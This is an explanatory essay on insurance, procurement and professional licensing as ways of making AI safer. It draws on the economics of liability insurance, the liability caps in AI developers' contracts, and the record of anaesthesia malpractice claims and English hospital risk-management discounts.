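# Insurance, public procurement and professional licensing as means of making AI safer: the record in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

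## How insurers, public buyers and licensing boards come to influence safety

Governments usually try to make dangerous activities safer by writing rules and punishing those who break them. Other institutions can also press firms and professionals to take care. An insurer can refuse to cover a company, a government department can refuse to buy from it, and a licensing board can bar a person from practising. Each can also attach conditions to its approval, some of which concern safety. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators have worked under such conditions for decades, and lawyers, insurers and policy researchers now propose similar ones for companies that build and use advanced artificial intelligence. It is easier to establish that these conditions existed in the older industries than how much harm they prevented.

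### Liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to others. A café owner who leaves a wet floor unmarked may have to pay for the broken wrist of a customer who slips. Usually the customer must show that the owner was careless. Under strict liability, which many legal systems apply to the makers of defective products, the owner would have to pay even if no one was careless. The prospect of paying gives people a reason to take care, but only up to the value of what they own. A café worth $40,000 loses no more from a $4 million judgment than from a $40,000 one. Lawyers call defendants who cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof", and the threat of damages does not fully deter them.

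Insurance shifts the cost of a loss to a company in return for a fee, called the premium. In car insurance, the driver pays the premium and the insurer pays for crashes up to a maximum, called the policy limit. An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy does not cover, such as damage done while racing. In underwriting, the insurer decides whom to cover, on what terms and at what price. Experience rating means basing the premium on the driver's own past claims.

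Insurers worry that people may take less care when someone else will pay for the loss (moral hazard), and that the riskiest people tend to be the keenest buyers of cover (adverse selection). Either problem can ruin an insurer that ignores how its customers behave. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven regulation-like things that liability insurers do in response, including pricing by risk, writing conditions into the contract, advising customers on preventing losses and paying for safety research. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every covered loss that does not happen. Economists have long disagreed about whether these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance itself encourages.

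### Public contracts and professional licences

A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to sell to a public buyer or to receive payment from it. A school district that hires a bus company can insist on seat belts, drug tests for drivers and a right to inspect the garage. It needs no new law to do so, but the conditions bind only companies that want the contract. The district may rely on accreditation, a finding by an outside body that an organisation meets a standard, instead of sending its own inspectors. Private buyers make similar demands, sometimes because a regulator obliges them to. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that must include a right to inspect third parties in their contracts with them, and must pressure or punish those they catch breaking the rules.

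A professional licence is permission to do a certain kind of work. In many places, electricians must pass an exam before wiring houses for a living, and a licensing board can suspend an electrician's licence if their work starts fires. Unlike an insurer, the board sells nothing to the electrician's customers and pays nothing when a house burns down.

### The gatekeeper, and four questions to ask about one

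In legal scholarship, a gatekeeper is a party that can stop something by declining to take part. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) used the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and asked when the law should hold them liable for failing to do so. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) applied it to insurers. Most people cannot buy a house without a mortgage, and lenders will not grant one without home insurance. In most American states drivers must have liability cover, and a doctor, lawyer or engineer can hardly practise without malpractice insurance. Public buyers and licensing boards work in much the same way. Each gatekeeper controls something valuable (cover, a contract or the right to practise), sets a requirement for getting it, checks whether applicants meet that requirement, and can refuse those who do not.

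Refusal can be very powerful. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, gives an example from outside safety. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut tankers carrying Iranian crude off from the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. The tankers could no longer unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. But making an activity safer takes more precision than stopping it, and four questions help to tell whether a gatekeeper can make an activity safer.

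Insurers, public buyers and licensing boards differ in how much they lose when harm occurs. An insurer pays only for losses that its policy covers, and only up to the limit. If the limit is $10 million and an accident does $1 billion of damage, others bear the remaining $990 million. A public buyer may lose a service it depends on, or it may lose very little. A licensing board has no money at stake, so its diligence has to come from professional duty, political pressure or concern for its reputation.

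A gatekeeper's influence also depends heavily on whether it can observe conduct. A car insurer can fit a device that records hard braking, but a licensing board often hears of bad work only when somebody complains. The law can also discourage inspection. In most American states, Logue notes, an insurer that inspects for safety carelessly may have to compensate the people who get hurt. Logue suggests this liability is one reason insurers inspect and instruct their customers surprisingly little, given how much they know.

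A gatekeeper's influence on safety also depends on whether it knows which precautions work. Insurers have sometimes been very good at learning this. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes for buildings, in 1896. American car insurers have long funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash tests influenced how manufacturers design cars, as CSIS recounts. Both bodies had a great many fires and crashes to learn from. Where accidents are rare or the technology is new, a gatekeeper has no such record and may end up asking for whatever is easiest to request, usually documents.

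Finally, a gatekeeper's influence depends on whether the firm can do without it. A surgeon cannot lawfully operate without a licence. An airline has more choice about buying insurance. American rules require it to carry accident liability cover but let it meet the requirement by setting aside its own funds, according to SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. Large companies can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A supplier that dislikes a government's terms can sell to private customers, and a policyholder can look for a less demanding insurer.

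### How this differs from direct regulation

The Federal Aviation Administration examines and certifies the design of a new type of airliner before the aircraft may carry passengers in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a reactor's design before a utility may build it. Both are direct regulation, in which a public agency looks at the hazardous thing itself and makes a legally binding decision about what is acceptable. Logue's example is an environmental agency that inspects a coal-fired power plant and orders the operator to take specified steps to cut emissions.

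An insurer seldom needs to order a precaution, because it can offer a discount for it and let the customer decide. Ben-Shahar and Logue think this is an advantage, since an agency must require a safety measure of everyone or no one, while a discount leads only those for whom the measure is worth its cost to adopt it. In the Cato Institute article they also argue that insurers often know more about risk than agencies do, because they already collect the data for pricing, and that competition gives them a stronger motive to use it. The argument depends on the price being roughly right. It is also weaker for bystanders, who have no say in whether a firm takes the discount.

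In practice the categories overlap. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927 and, as CSIS notes, every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, so most American drivers now buy a private company's product because the law requires it. A professional licence comes closest to direct regulation, because practising without one is usually illegal, but the board judges a person's competence and leaves individual decisions to that person. An agency also answers to a legislature, at least in principle, whereas an insurer answers to its owners. CSIS, which favours a larger role for insurance, concedes that there is "something uncomfortable" about leaving public safety standards to companies with no duty to weigh anything beyond their own losses.

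### Who builds AI, who uses it, and who carries the risk

A developer is a company that builds an AI model, and a deployer is an organisation that puts one to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Banks, hospitals, recruiters and law firms deploy them, often through a product that a software company has built on another company's model. A developer can also be a deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. When the two are separate, a standard contract settles much of what each owes the other if something goes wrong.

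These contracts protect the developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude compensation for lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap applies even to claims of negligence or strict product liability, as far as the law allows. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has the same 12-month cap, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Both contracts make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit the customer's purpose. Both companies promise to defend customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to this promise. CSIS points out that neither company makes such a promise for claims of death, bodily injury, discrimination in hiring, defamation or fraud.

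Suppose a hardware retailer pays $60,000 a year for a model and builds a home-repair assistant on it. The assistant gives a shopper dangerous advice about a gas boiler, and a court orders the retailer to pay $2 million. Under either contract, the retailer could ordinarily recover at most $60,000 from the developer, and quite possibly nothing. If the shopper also sued OpenAI over the retailer's application, OpenAI's terms would also require the retailer to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to that obligation.

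Caps of this kind are much older than today's AI industry. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability?* (2022) reported that 97% of vendors' standard forms limited the vendor's liability, and that 51% of those set the limit at 12 months' fees. Fewer than 3% of the forms drafted by customers started from that figure. AI vendors look only slightly more protective on this point: Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout, found caps in 88% of their contracts, against 81% for online software generally. The gap is wider in what vendors promise about the product. Only 17% of the AI contracts included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% for other online software. (OpenAI's agreement has such a warranty. Anthropic supplies its service "as is".)

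A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it, so it does not limit the injured shopper's claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, expects contracts to divide liability among the companies in an AI supply chain and negligence law to apply where there is no contract, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. In the European Union, a revised directive now extends strict product liability to software and AI systems, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains. Developers therefore remain exposed to claims from people with whom they have no contract, but they have largely shed liability to their own customers, who are best placed to notice a fault and to have a contract to sue on.

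In the developers' defence, CSIS argues that nobody yet has the data to price these risks, and that a company that cannot price its own exposure can hardly take on its customers' as well. It also reports, without giving figures, that even large deployers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell frontier models. Whatever the justification, the liability caps affect whom a gatekeeper can influence. An insurer puts the most pressure on whoever would have to pay without insurance. If that is the retailer, the insurer will ask about the retailer's testing, staff training and human review. The retailer can improve all of these, and can switch to another model, but it cannot retrain the one it rents.

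### What counts as success

The test of each of these channels is whether fewer people get hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a useful version for insurance, which succeeds as regulation when it leads to less harm than liability alone would have, even after allowing for moral hazard. This is a demanding standard, because an insurer that only offsets the carelessness its own policies encouraged does not meet it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

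Falling insurance payouts are weak evidence of safety, because a firm can reduce its liability and save its insurer money without preventing any accidents, for instance by destroying records that would prove its negligence. Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and cites research on employment insurers that mostly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to promote a healthy workplace. Certificates, training logs and written policies are even weaker evidence, since a firm can produce them without changing what it does.

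Comparing injury counts can also mislead, because the people who accept scrutiny may already be more careful. One American study that Trout describes separated this effect from that of the scrutiny itself. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and they became 30% safer still once monitoring started. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers would have attributed both differences to monitoring. Researchers can often do better with a natural experiment, in which a change in law or circumstance affects some groups and not others. If one state changes its malpractice rules and its neighbour does not, researchers can estimate the effect of the change by comparing later trends in patient injuries in the two states.

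Researchers can compare how often common harms occur before and after a new insurance rule. Reactor meltdowns are too rare for this, so researchers have to use near misses, equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns instead. These measures are informative only to the extent that they tend to precede accidents, which may be unknown for a new technology.

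## How insurance can raise or lower the care a firm takes

Insurance can make a firm more or less careful, depending mostly on whether the firm could have paid for the harm itself and whether the insurer can tell how careful the firm is. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked this out in a series of mathematical papers. In *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), he compared insurers that know how their customers behave with insurers that do not, and concluded that selling insurance benefits society even though it alters the incentive to take care. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he studied firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, and found that requiring them to insure could improve or worsen their conduct.

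### A $10 billion accident and a $1 billion company

Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion runs a chemical plant. An accident would do $10 billion of harm to the people who live nearby, and the company is strictly liable for it. The chance of an accident is 1% a year. A safety system costing $30 million a year would cut that to 0.5%.

In a simplified form of Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident in a given year. If L is the harm and A is the firm's assets, the best choice for society is the x that minimises

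x + p(x) · L

This is the cost of care plus the expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, however, so it minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever of the two is smaller. When A is smaller than L, the firm stops spending on care too early.

The safety system at the chemical plant costs $30 million and cuts the expected harm to society from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the company ought to install it. But the company's own expected loss falls only from $10 million to $5 million. If it considers only its own accounts, it won't install the system. The system would pay for itself only if the company had at least $6 billion to lose.

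Shavell points out that such firms also do too much of the dangerous activity. The company will keep the plant open as long as it earns more than $10 million a year before accident costs, although even a well-run plant costs society $80 million a year in precautions and expected harm.

A negligence rule would help a little. If courts treat the safety system as due care, a company that installs it owes nothing when an accident happens anyway, so the system removes the whole $10 million expected loss instead of half of it. That would persuade a company with $3 billion to install the system, but not this one. Care is also slightly cheaper for a judgment-proof firm than it looks, because the firm pays for it partly with money it might otherwise lose to its victims, a point Trout credits to the economist T. Randolph Beard. Here the effect is worth $150,000 a year.

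The company also would not choose to insure against the full harm. Without the safety system, full cover would cost about $100 million a year, and $90 million of that would go toward harm the company would not have to pay for if it were uninsured. Shavell shows that a firm in this position buys no cover if it cares only about average results, and that a firm that dislikes risk buys cover only if its assets are above a certain level.

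### What compulsory cover changes

Suppose the law now makes the company insure. The sums below leave out the insurer's overheads and profit.

| Who pays, and how | Yearly cost without the safety system | Yearly cost with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society as a whole | $100 million | $80 million |
| Company, uninsured | $10 million | $35 million |
| Company, full cover, premium based on its risk | $100 million | $80 million |
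| Company, full cover, flat premium | $100 million | $130 million |
| Company, $500 million policy, premium based on its risk | $15 million | $37.5 million |

If the company is fully insured and its premium is based on risk, it faces the same costs as society. The insurer charges $100 million without the system and $50 million with it, so the company installs it. This result makes compulsory insurance attractive to economists, because a company with only $1 billion now pays every year for the risk of a $10 billion accident.

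A flat premium has the opposite effect. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company has the system and charges $100 million either way, the system saves the company nothing. The company's own $1 billion is no longer at risk, so it also loses its original $5 million incentive. An uninsured company would buy a $3 million alarm that cut the risk by as much, but the insured one would not. Shavell's example was an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant, and so has less reason to pay for frequent inspections or better training. Compulsory cover at a flat premium can still close plants that are not worth their risk, because the company must now earn more than $100 million a year to justify running the plant, even though it makes the operators of the remaining plants less careful.

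The $500 million policy changes very little. In an accident the company still loses everything, because the policy leaves $9.5 billion of damages unpaid. The safety system saves it $2.5 million in premiums and $5 million in expected losses of its own, far less than the system's $30 million cost. The policy limit would have to reach $5 billion before the system paid for itself. A low limit can even do harm. Ben-Shahar and Logue note in their Cato Institute article that policy limits, rather than legal remedies, tend to determine what injured people settle for. If the victims took the $500 million and left the company's assets alone, the system would save the company only $2.5 million a year, half of what it saved with no insurance. Victims of a $10 billion disaster would probably not settle for so little, but the example shows why a law that requires too little insurance may achieve nothing.

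Lawmakers could instead require the company to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two approaches and warns that either can shut out firms with few assets. If a company needed at least $6 billion to run such a plant, it would install the safety system without an insurer having to check for it. But the rule would also exclude a company that could easily afford $80 million a year for the system and the expected harm but does not have $6 billion.

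### Why a clean record reveals little

The good result in the table requires the insurer to know how careful the company is. Car insurers learn a lot about how careful drivers are from their claims, because crashes are common. At the chemical plant, however, a company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if it lacks the safety system and about a 95% chance with the system in place. An insurer that started with no idea whether the company had the system would be only 51% sure that it did after ten years without an accident. It would need more than 200 such years to be 75% sure.

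An accident gives the insurer more information, but it comes too late. Shavell notes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that even fully insured customers have some reason to take care if claims raise their future premiums. But premium increases after an accident would have to total $6 billion to make the safety system worthwhile, and a company worth $1 billion would close before paying that much.

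An insurer that covered a thousand plants with the system and a thousand without it would expect about five accidents a year in the first group and ten in the second, and would soon learn how much the system reduces accidents. Few industries with catastrophic risks are that large. Insurers can also model how an accident would happen instead of counting past ones. Trout mentions physics-based models of hurricane damage and epidemiological models of disease. Such models are only as good as the modellers' understanding of the hazard, and someone still has to check whether each customer has taken the precautions included in the model.

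### The insurer's tools

Insurers gather information for pricing through application forms, site surveys and bureaus that pool claims data. The Cato Institute article cites some direct evidence that experience rating, which bases a firm's premiums on its past claims, has made workplaces safer when used in workers' compensation, the compulsory cover for injuries at work. The effect is especially clear at larger firms, which have enough injuries for their records to be a useful measure of risk. Where insurers are less sure of the risk, prices reflect it less closely. Baker and Swedloff describe research on insurance that covers company directors against shareholder lawsuits. The insurers said they worked hard to price by risk, but their prices differed little compared with the sums at stake, and they gave no discounts for specific precautions.

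With a **deductible**, the customer pays the first part of any loss. In an example from Shavell, a customer faces a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 and could cut that chance to 7% by spending $1,000. With full cover, the customer has no reason to spend the money. If the policy pays only $60,000, the customer bears the other $40,000, so the precaution saves the customer $1,200 on average, more than the $1,000 it costs. The premium also falls to $4,200, from $10,000 for full cover. But this works only if the customer has $40,000 to pay. The chemical company could pay a deductible of at most $1 billion, everything it has, which would only restore the $5 million incentive it had before it was insured.

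An insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous customer, which is a serious threat to a firm that must have insurance and cannot get it elsewhere. A judgment-proof firm that would rather not insure has no reason to fear refusal unless the law requires it to have insurance. A competing insurer may also take the business, and critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers underpricing risks to gain market share.

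**Inspection** lets insurers assess a firm's care when its record is uninformative. Pollution insurers send engineers to check how a landfill was built and how its staff dispose of waste. But equipment is much easier to check than behaviour. Shavell observes that an insurer can cheaply confirm that a utility has bought a safety device, but may have no good way of telling how well the utility trains its operators. Inspections also cost too much for small policies, which is one reason insurers do far more to reduce the losses of large commercial customers than those of households and small businesses.

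A cheaper approach is to write the precaution into the policy as a condition and check it only after a claim. Shavell shows that this can work as well as checking beforehand when customers have the assets to pay for the harm they do, but it does not work on the chemical company. Suppose the insurer charges $50 million on the understanding that the safety system is in place, and pays nothing if it was not. Leaving the system out saves the company $30 million a year and exposes it to a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, an average cost of $10 million a year. The company therefore leaves it out, and after an accident the victims have no policy to claim on. Exclusions can be weak for other reasons too. Directors' policies exclude fraud, but Baker and Swedloff explain that the exclusion usually applies only after a court has made a final finding of fraud, which never happens in a case that settles.

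Insurers' advice should be unusually credible, since they pay if it is wrong. Workers' compensation insurers show employers how to rearrange workplaces and train staff, and product liability insurers review designs and warnings. But some customers do not want this help. A senior official in directors' insurance recalled preparing detailed safety recommendations for a customer, who sent them back because the firm did not want them in its files. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, whose research Baker and Swedloff describe, thought customers probably refuse help because executives buy this insurance with shareholders' money and do not want an insurer limiting their freedom. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that competitors can copy an insurer's advice without paying for it.

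The same problem affects **research**. An insurer that pays for a crash test also makes its rivals' customers safer, so insurers usually have to share the cost. American car insurers managed this, but Trout considers such cooperation the exception. **Lobbying** for stricter rules also benefits every insurer, whether or not it contributes. Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags, while directors' insurers have hardly tried to influence public regulation. However, *The Dark Side of Insurance*, by Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, argues that insurers can profit from higher risks, which increase demand for their product, and might lobby for policies that raise risk. Other scholars dispute this.

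### Regulation or damage control?

Legal scholars disagree about how much insurance affects the care firms take. Ben-Shahar and Logue are the most optimistic, and *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) makes their full case for insurers over government agencies. Their argument leads them to see a stronger case for strict liability for manufacturers, because it puts the risk with the insurer that can reduce it. With power tools, for example, the manufacturer's liability insurer asks about designs, quality controls and sales, while a health insurer does not know which tools its customers own or how they use them.

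Baker and Swedloff, also writing in 2012, are more cautious. They offer their list of insurers' activities as a framework for further research, and their cases range from car insurers, who fund safety research, to insurers of company directors, who do little to prevent losses.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that the optimists expect far too much. They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but in their view most of what insurers do only limits the extra carelessness that insurance creates, and so does not amount to regulation. They do not even count a deductible as a tool for controlling carelessness, because it is simply the uninsured part of the loss. Trout replies that small deductibles can affect behaviour out of proportion to their size. That may be true of patients deciding whether to see a doctor, but the chemical company's deductible can at best restore the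 incentive the company had before it was insured.

Much of the disagreement depends on what one compares insurance with. A second chemical company, which owns $10 billion, would gain the full $50 million from the safety system without insurance, and so would install it. Full cover at a flat premium would remove that gain, and a premium based perfectly on risk would only restore it. Anyone who compared closely monitored customers with unmonitored ones would credit the insurer with a large improvement, although the company would have been just as careful uninsured. For the company with $1 billion, the same risk-based premium raises the gain from $5 million to $50 million, a real improvement over having no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz's case is therefore strong for solvent, well-informed firms, and Ben-Shahar and Logue's for firms that cannot pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue would add that even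 a rich company may not know which precautions work until an insurer prices them, which is plausible but assumes that the insurer knows which ones work.

The evidence is mixed. Trout cites studies of environmental harm that find a strong judgment-proof effect, meaning that firms take less care when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. One of these, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, found that compulsory insurance could improve matters. Most drivers also could not pay for the worst harm they might cause. Baker and Swedloff suggest that it makes little sense to worry about insurance weakening drivers' fear of being sued, because without insurance they would hardly be worth suing. Yet Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's 2004 study of traffic deaths found strong evidence that car insurance makes people less careful. Insurance has not clearly overcome moral hazard even among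 drivers, who could in principle be the ideal customers for regulation by insurance.

### When insurance is most likely to help

Trout tries to draw a general test from these successes and failures and then applies it to AI developers. Under this test, insurance can reduce harm only if something was already making firms too careless and the insurer can correct it. A lack of assets is one cause of such carelessness, and Trout lists several others.

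How much insurance adds to a firm's care depends partly on who gets hurt. A manufacturer already has a reason to take care if its customers can stop buying a product that injures them. People who live near a chemical plant usually don't buy from it, so they can't respond this way. Trout therefore expects insurance to add more where the victims are bystanders. Competition can also discourage safety research, because a firm bears the cost while its rivals share the benefit. A group of insurers may be better placed to pay for that research.

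A firm's prospects matter as well as its assets. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric point out that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits too. If the chemical company expected future profits worth $2 billion today, it would have $3 billion to lose, and the safety system would be worth $15 million a year to it instead of $5 million. But a firm that is likely to fail anyway for ordinary business reasons may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps much in such cases. Trout disagrees, arguing that insurers can enforce safety codes and refuse cover as well as adjust premiums.

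Some firms expect the government to rescue them or compensate their victims. Others underestimate rare disasters, or have managers who will have left before one happens. Trout thinks insurers can correct for this, partly because their own regulators make them plan for bad years. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. But an insurer could meet that standard and still be ruined by an event with a one-in-500 chance of happening in a given year, and firms have the weakest incentives to prevent accidents that rare.

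In Trout's account, whether an insurer works to prevent losses depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Inspecting large commercial customers is worth the cost. High policy limits help, because an insurer that could lose billions in a single accident cannot wait to learn about the risk from claims. Clear and strict liability also helps, because it leaves insurers less to gain from legal defence. Specialist insurers tend to control moral hazard better than general ones. Mutual insurers do particularly well because their policyholders own them and so keep what they save by preventing losses. Competition sometimes pushes insurers to try harder, but an insurer with few rivals keeps more of the benefit of any safety research it pays for.

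Trout draws these conditions largely from economic theory and cases other scholars had collected. Trout does not estimate how much each one matters, and acknowledges that few studies can isolate the effect of insurance on losses. The article also reviews how insurers have priced catastrophes, and finds that they generally cope with hazards they can identify, even when the odds are uncertain, but struggle with hazards nobody has thought of. Trout, who works for an underwriting firm, doubts that any other institution does better.

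## Premiums and pooled claims data: malpractice insurance in medicine

Malpractice insurance pays for the harm that doctors and hospitals do when they treat patients negligently. Insurers seldom charge careful doctors much less than careless ones, although they seem well placed to prevent injuries. Few doctors could pay for the lifelong care of a brain-damaged child without insurance, and insurers hold the records of many thousands of accidents. The best-known safety improvement connected with malpractice insurance was in anaesthesia, and it probably owed more to insurers' records than to their premiums.

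### What a doctor's premium depends on

Insurers in the United States set a doctor's premium mainly by specialty and location. A neurosurgeon pays many times what a psychiatrist pays, and an obstetrician in Miami pays several times what one in Minnesota does. The doctor's own claims history usually matters much less.

Most doctors have too few claims against them for insurers to judge how careful they are. Suppose careful surgeons have a successful claim against them once every 40 years on average and careless surgeons once every 20, and there are equal numbers of each. Over ten years, about 22% of the careful surgeons and 39% of the careless ones would have at least one. If the insurer raised the premium of every surgeon with a claim, more than a third of those paying the surcharge would be careful, and most of the careless surgeons would not pay it.

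A claim is also weak evidence of bad care. Patients lose about 80% of American malpractice trials, but fewer than one claim in 20 ends in a verdict. About a third end in a settlement with a payment, and the rest end without one. These figures come from a 2022 article by David Studdert and Mark Hall in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted in *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022), a medical blog post by gutsandgrowth. Many harmed patients never claim. In England's National Health Service (NHS), claims can take many years to arrive and represent only a fraction of incidents, according to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) of NHS Resolution, the agency that handles them.

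Pricing by specialty gives an individual doctor little financial reason to take more care. Suppose a state has 1,000 anaesthetists who each pay $30,000 a year in premiums, all of which goes to injured patients. A monitor costing $5,000 a year would halve the claims an anaesthetist could expect. If one anaesthetist buys it, the insurer saves $15,000 a year on average, and everyone's premium falls by $15. If all 1,000 buy it, everyone's premium falls by $15,000. An anaesthetist who buys the monitor alone therefore loses money, although each would save $10,000 a year if they all bought it. The insurer could address this by offering a discount for the monitor, or the profession could require everyone to use it.

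### Anaesthetists open the claims files

High and rising malpractice premiums gave American anaesthetists in the early 1980s a strong shared reason to act. They faced a small share of all malpractice claims but a much larger share of the payouts, because their accidents so often killed patients or caused brain damage. They could campaign for laws that made it harder to sue, or try to have fewer accidents. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, argued that preventing accidents mattered as much as changing the law in controlling the cost of insurance.

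General anaesthesia weakens or stops a patient's breathing, so the anaesthetist has to keep oxygen flowing, often through a tube in the windpipe. If the tube goes into the gullet, or comes loose from the ventilator, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Such accidents were too rare for any one anaesthetist to learn much from personal experience, but insurers had files on hundreds of them.

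In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project, sending anaesthetists to insurers' offices to read the files of finished cases and record the events, the injury and the insurer's payment on a standard form. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) used 1,175 of these claims, filed between 1974 and 1988 against doctors covered by 17 insurers. Reviewers had enough information in 1,097 cases to judge whether better monitoring could have prevented the injury, even with a device that did not exist at the time. They concluded that it could have in just under a third of those cases. The pulse oximeter and the capnograph would have prevented most of these injuries. The pulse oximeter is a clip that measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger, and the capnograph detects carbon dioxide in the patient's breath,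 showing whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe.

Harvard Medical School's nine teaching hospitals, which insured themselves through their own company, had already acted on a smaller set of claims. The company asked whether the worst anaesthesia accidents were preventable, and in response the anaesthesia department's risk management committee reviewed past claims and drafted rules. The hospitals adopted the rules in 1985, and Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986) published them in *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing circuit disconnected. The committee expected its colleagues to resist mandatory rules, but they did not.

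The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in October 1986. By 1987, some insurers were charging less to anaesthetists who followed such standards. The discounts gave anaesthetists elsewhere a reason to adopt the standards, but came too late to explain why Harvard wrote its own. They also rewarded buying equipment, which an insurer could check more easily than an anaesthetist's attentiveness.

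*Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989) examined whether the standards had worked by reviewing the accidents that doctors reported to Harvard's insurer between 1976 and 1988. In about a million operations, anaesthesia alone caused eleven major accidents. Eight looked preventable, because the patient did not receive enough oxygen or the anaesthetist failed to ventilate the lungs. Only one of the eleven happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985.

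### How much credit the standards deserve

The difference between ten accidents before the standards and one after could be due to chance. The later period made up about a quarter of the total, so even if the standards had no effect, there was about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the eleven accidents would fall in it. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government's health research agency, notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

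Pulse oximeters complicate the comparison further, because they spread through American operating theatres in the same years as the standards. The original Harvard rules allowed anaesthetists to use one but did not require it, so part of any improvement may be due to the device and would have happened without a rule. The closed claims study supports the use of oximeters, but its reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have made them too ready to believe that an alarm would have prevented the harm.

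Researchers have also tested the oximeter directly in a randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients. Anaesthetists who had one noticed low oxygen far more often and changed treatment in response, but their patients had about as many complications after surgery as patients treated without one. This is evidence against a large everyday benefit, but the trial was too small to detect an effect on the major accidents the oximeter was supposed to prevent. At the rate in Eichhorn's data, only about 0.2 such accidents would be expected in a trial of this size.

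Anaesthesia had also been getting safer before 1985, as doctors gained more predictable drugs and better ventilators, and it kept improving for decades afterwards. In wealthy countries, anaesthesia itself now kills about seven or eight patients per million. Nobody has worked out how much of this improvement is due to the standards.

Anaesthetists' premiums later fell in real terms, which insurers and doctors often cite as a sign of success. But Studdert and Hall found that paid claims against doctors fell by 75% in 20 years across American medicine. Their possible explanations include laws restricting lawsuits and greater openness with patients about mistakes. Fewer claims therefore do not prove that anaesthesia became safer.

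The standards probably saved lives. Doctors understand well how lack of oxygen kills, and an alarm that sounds when a tube disconnects gives them time to reconnect it. There were too few accidents to estimate how many lives were saved, or to separate the effect of the rules from that of the equipment that came with them.

### England's discounts for safer hospitals

England offers a more direct test of the effect of price. Its public hospitals get their cover from a state-run pool, the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts (a trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals). All trusts belong, and the scheme can hardly refuse to cover a public hospital, so it has to influence them through what it charges. Each year the trusts pay in enough to cover that year's claims, with nothing set aside for later ones. NHS Resolution, which runs the scheme, paid out £3.2 billion on clinical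 claims across all its schemes in 2025/26, and had provisions of about £60 billion for future payments.

In the 2000s the scheme sent assessors to check how well each hospital managed risk. A hospital that met the basic standards, level 1, paid 10% less for the next two years. The discount was 20% at level 2 and 30% at level 3. The average trust contributed £1.7 million, according to Medical Xpress (2008), so reaching level 3 saved it about £510,000 a year. The scheme has since ended these discounts.

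In *Risk management standards in NHS hospitals and the frequency of hospital-acquired infections* (2008), the economists Paul Fenn, Alastair Gray, Neil Rickman and their colleagues examined whether hospitals at higher levels were safer. They measured safety by bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, because every English hospital had to report them from 2001. The study compared hospitals as they moved between levels up to September 2005, allowing for how busy each was and what kinds of patients it treated. Hospitals at level 2 or 3 had 11% to 20% fewer infections than these factors would predict.

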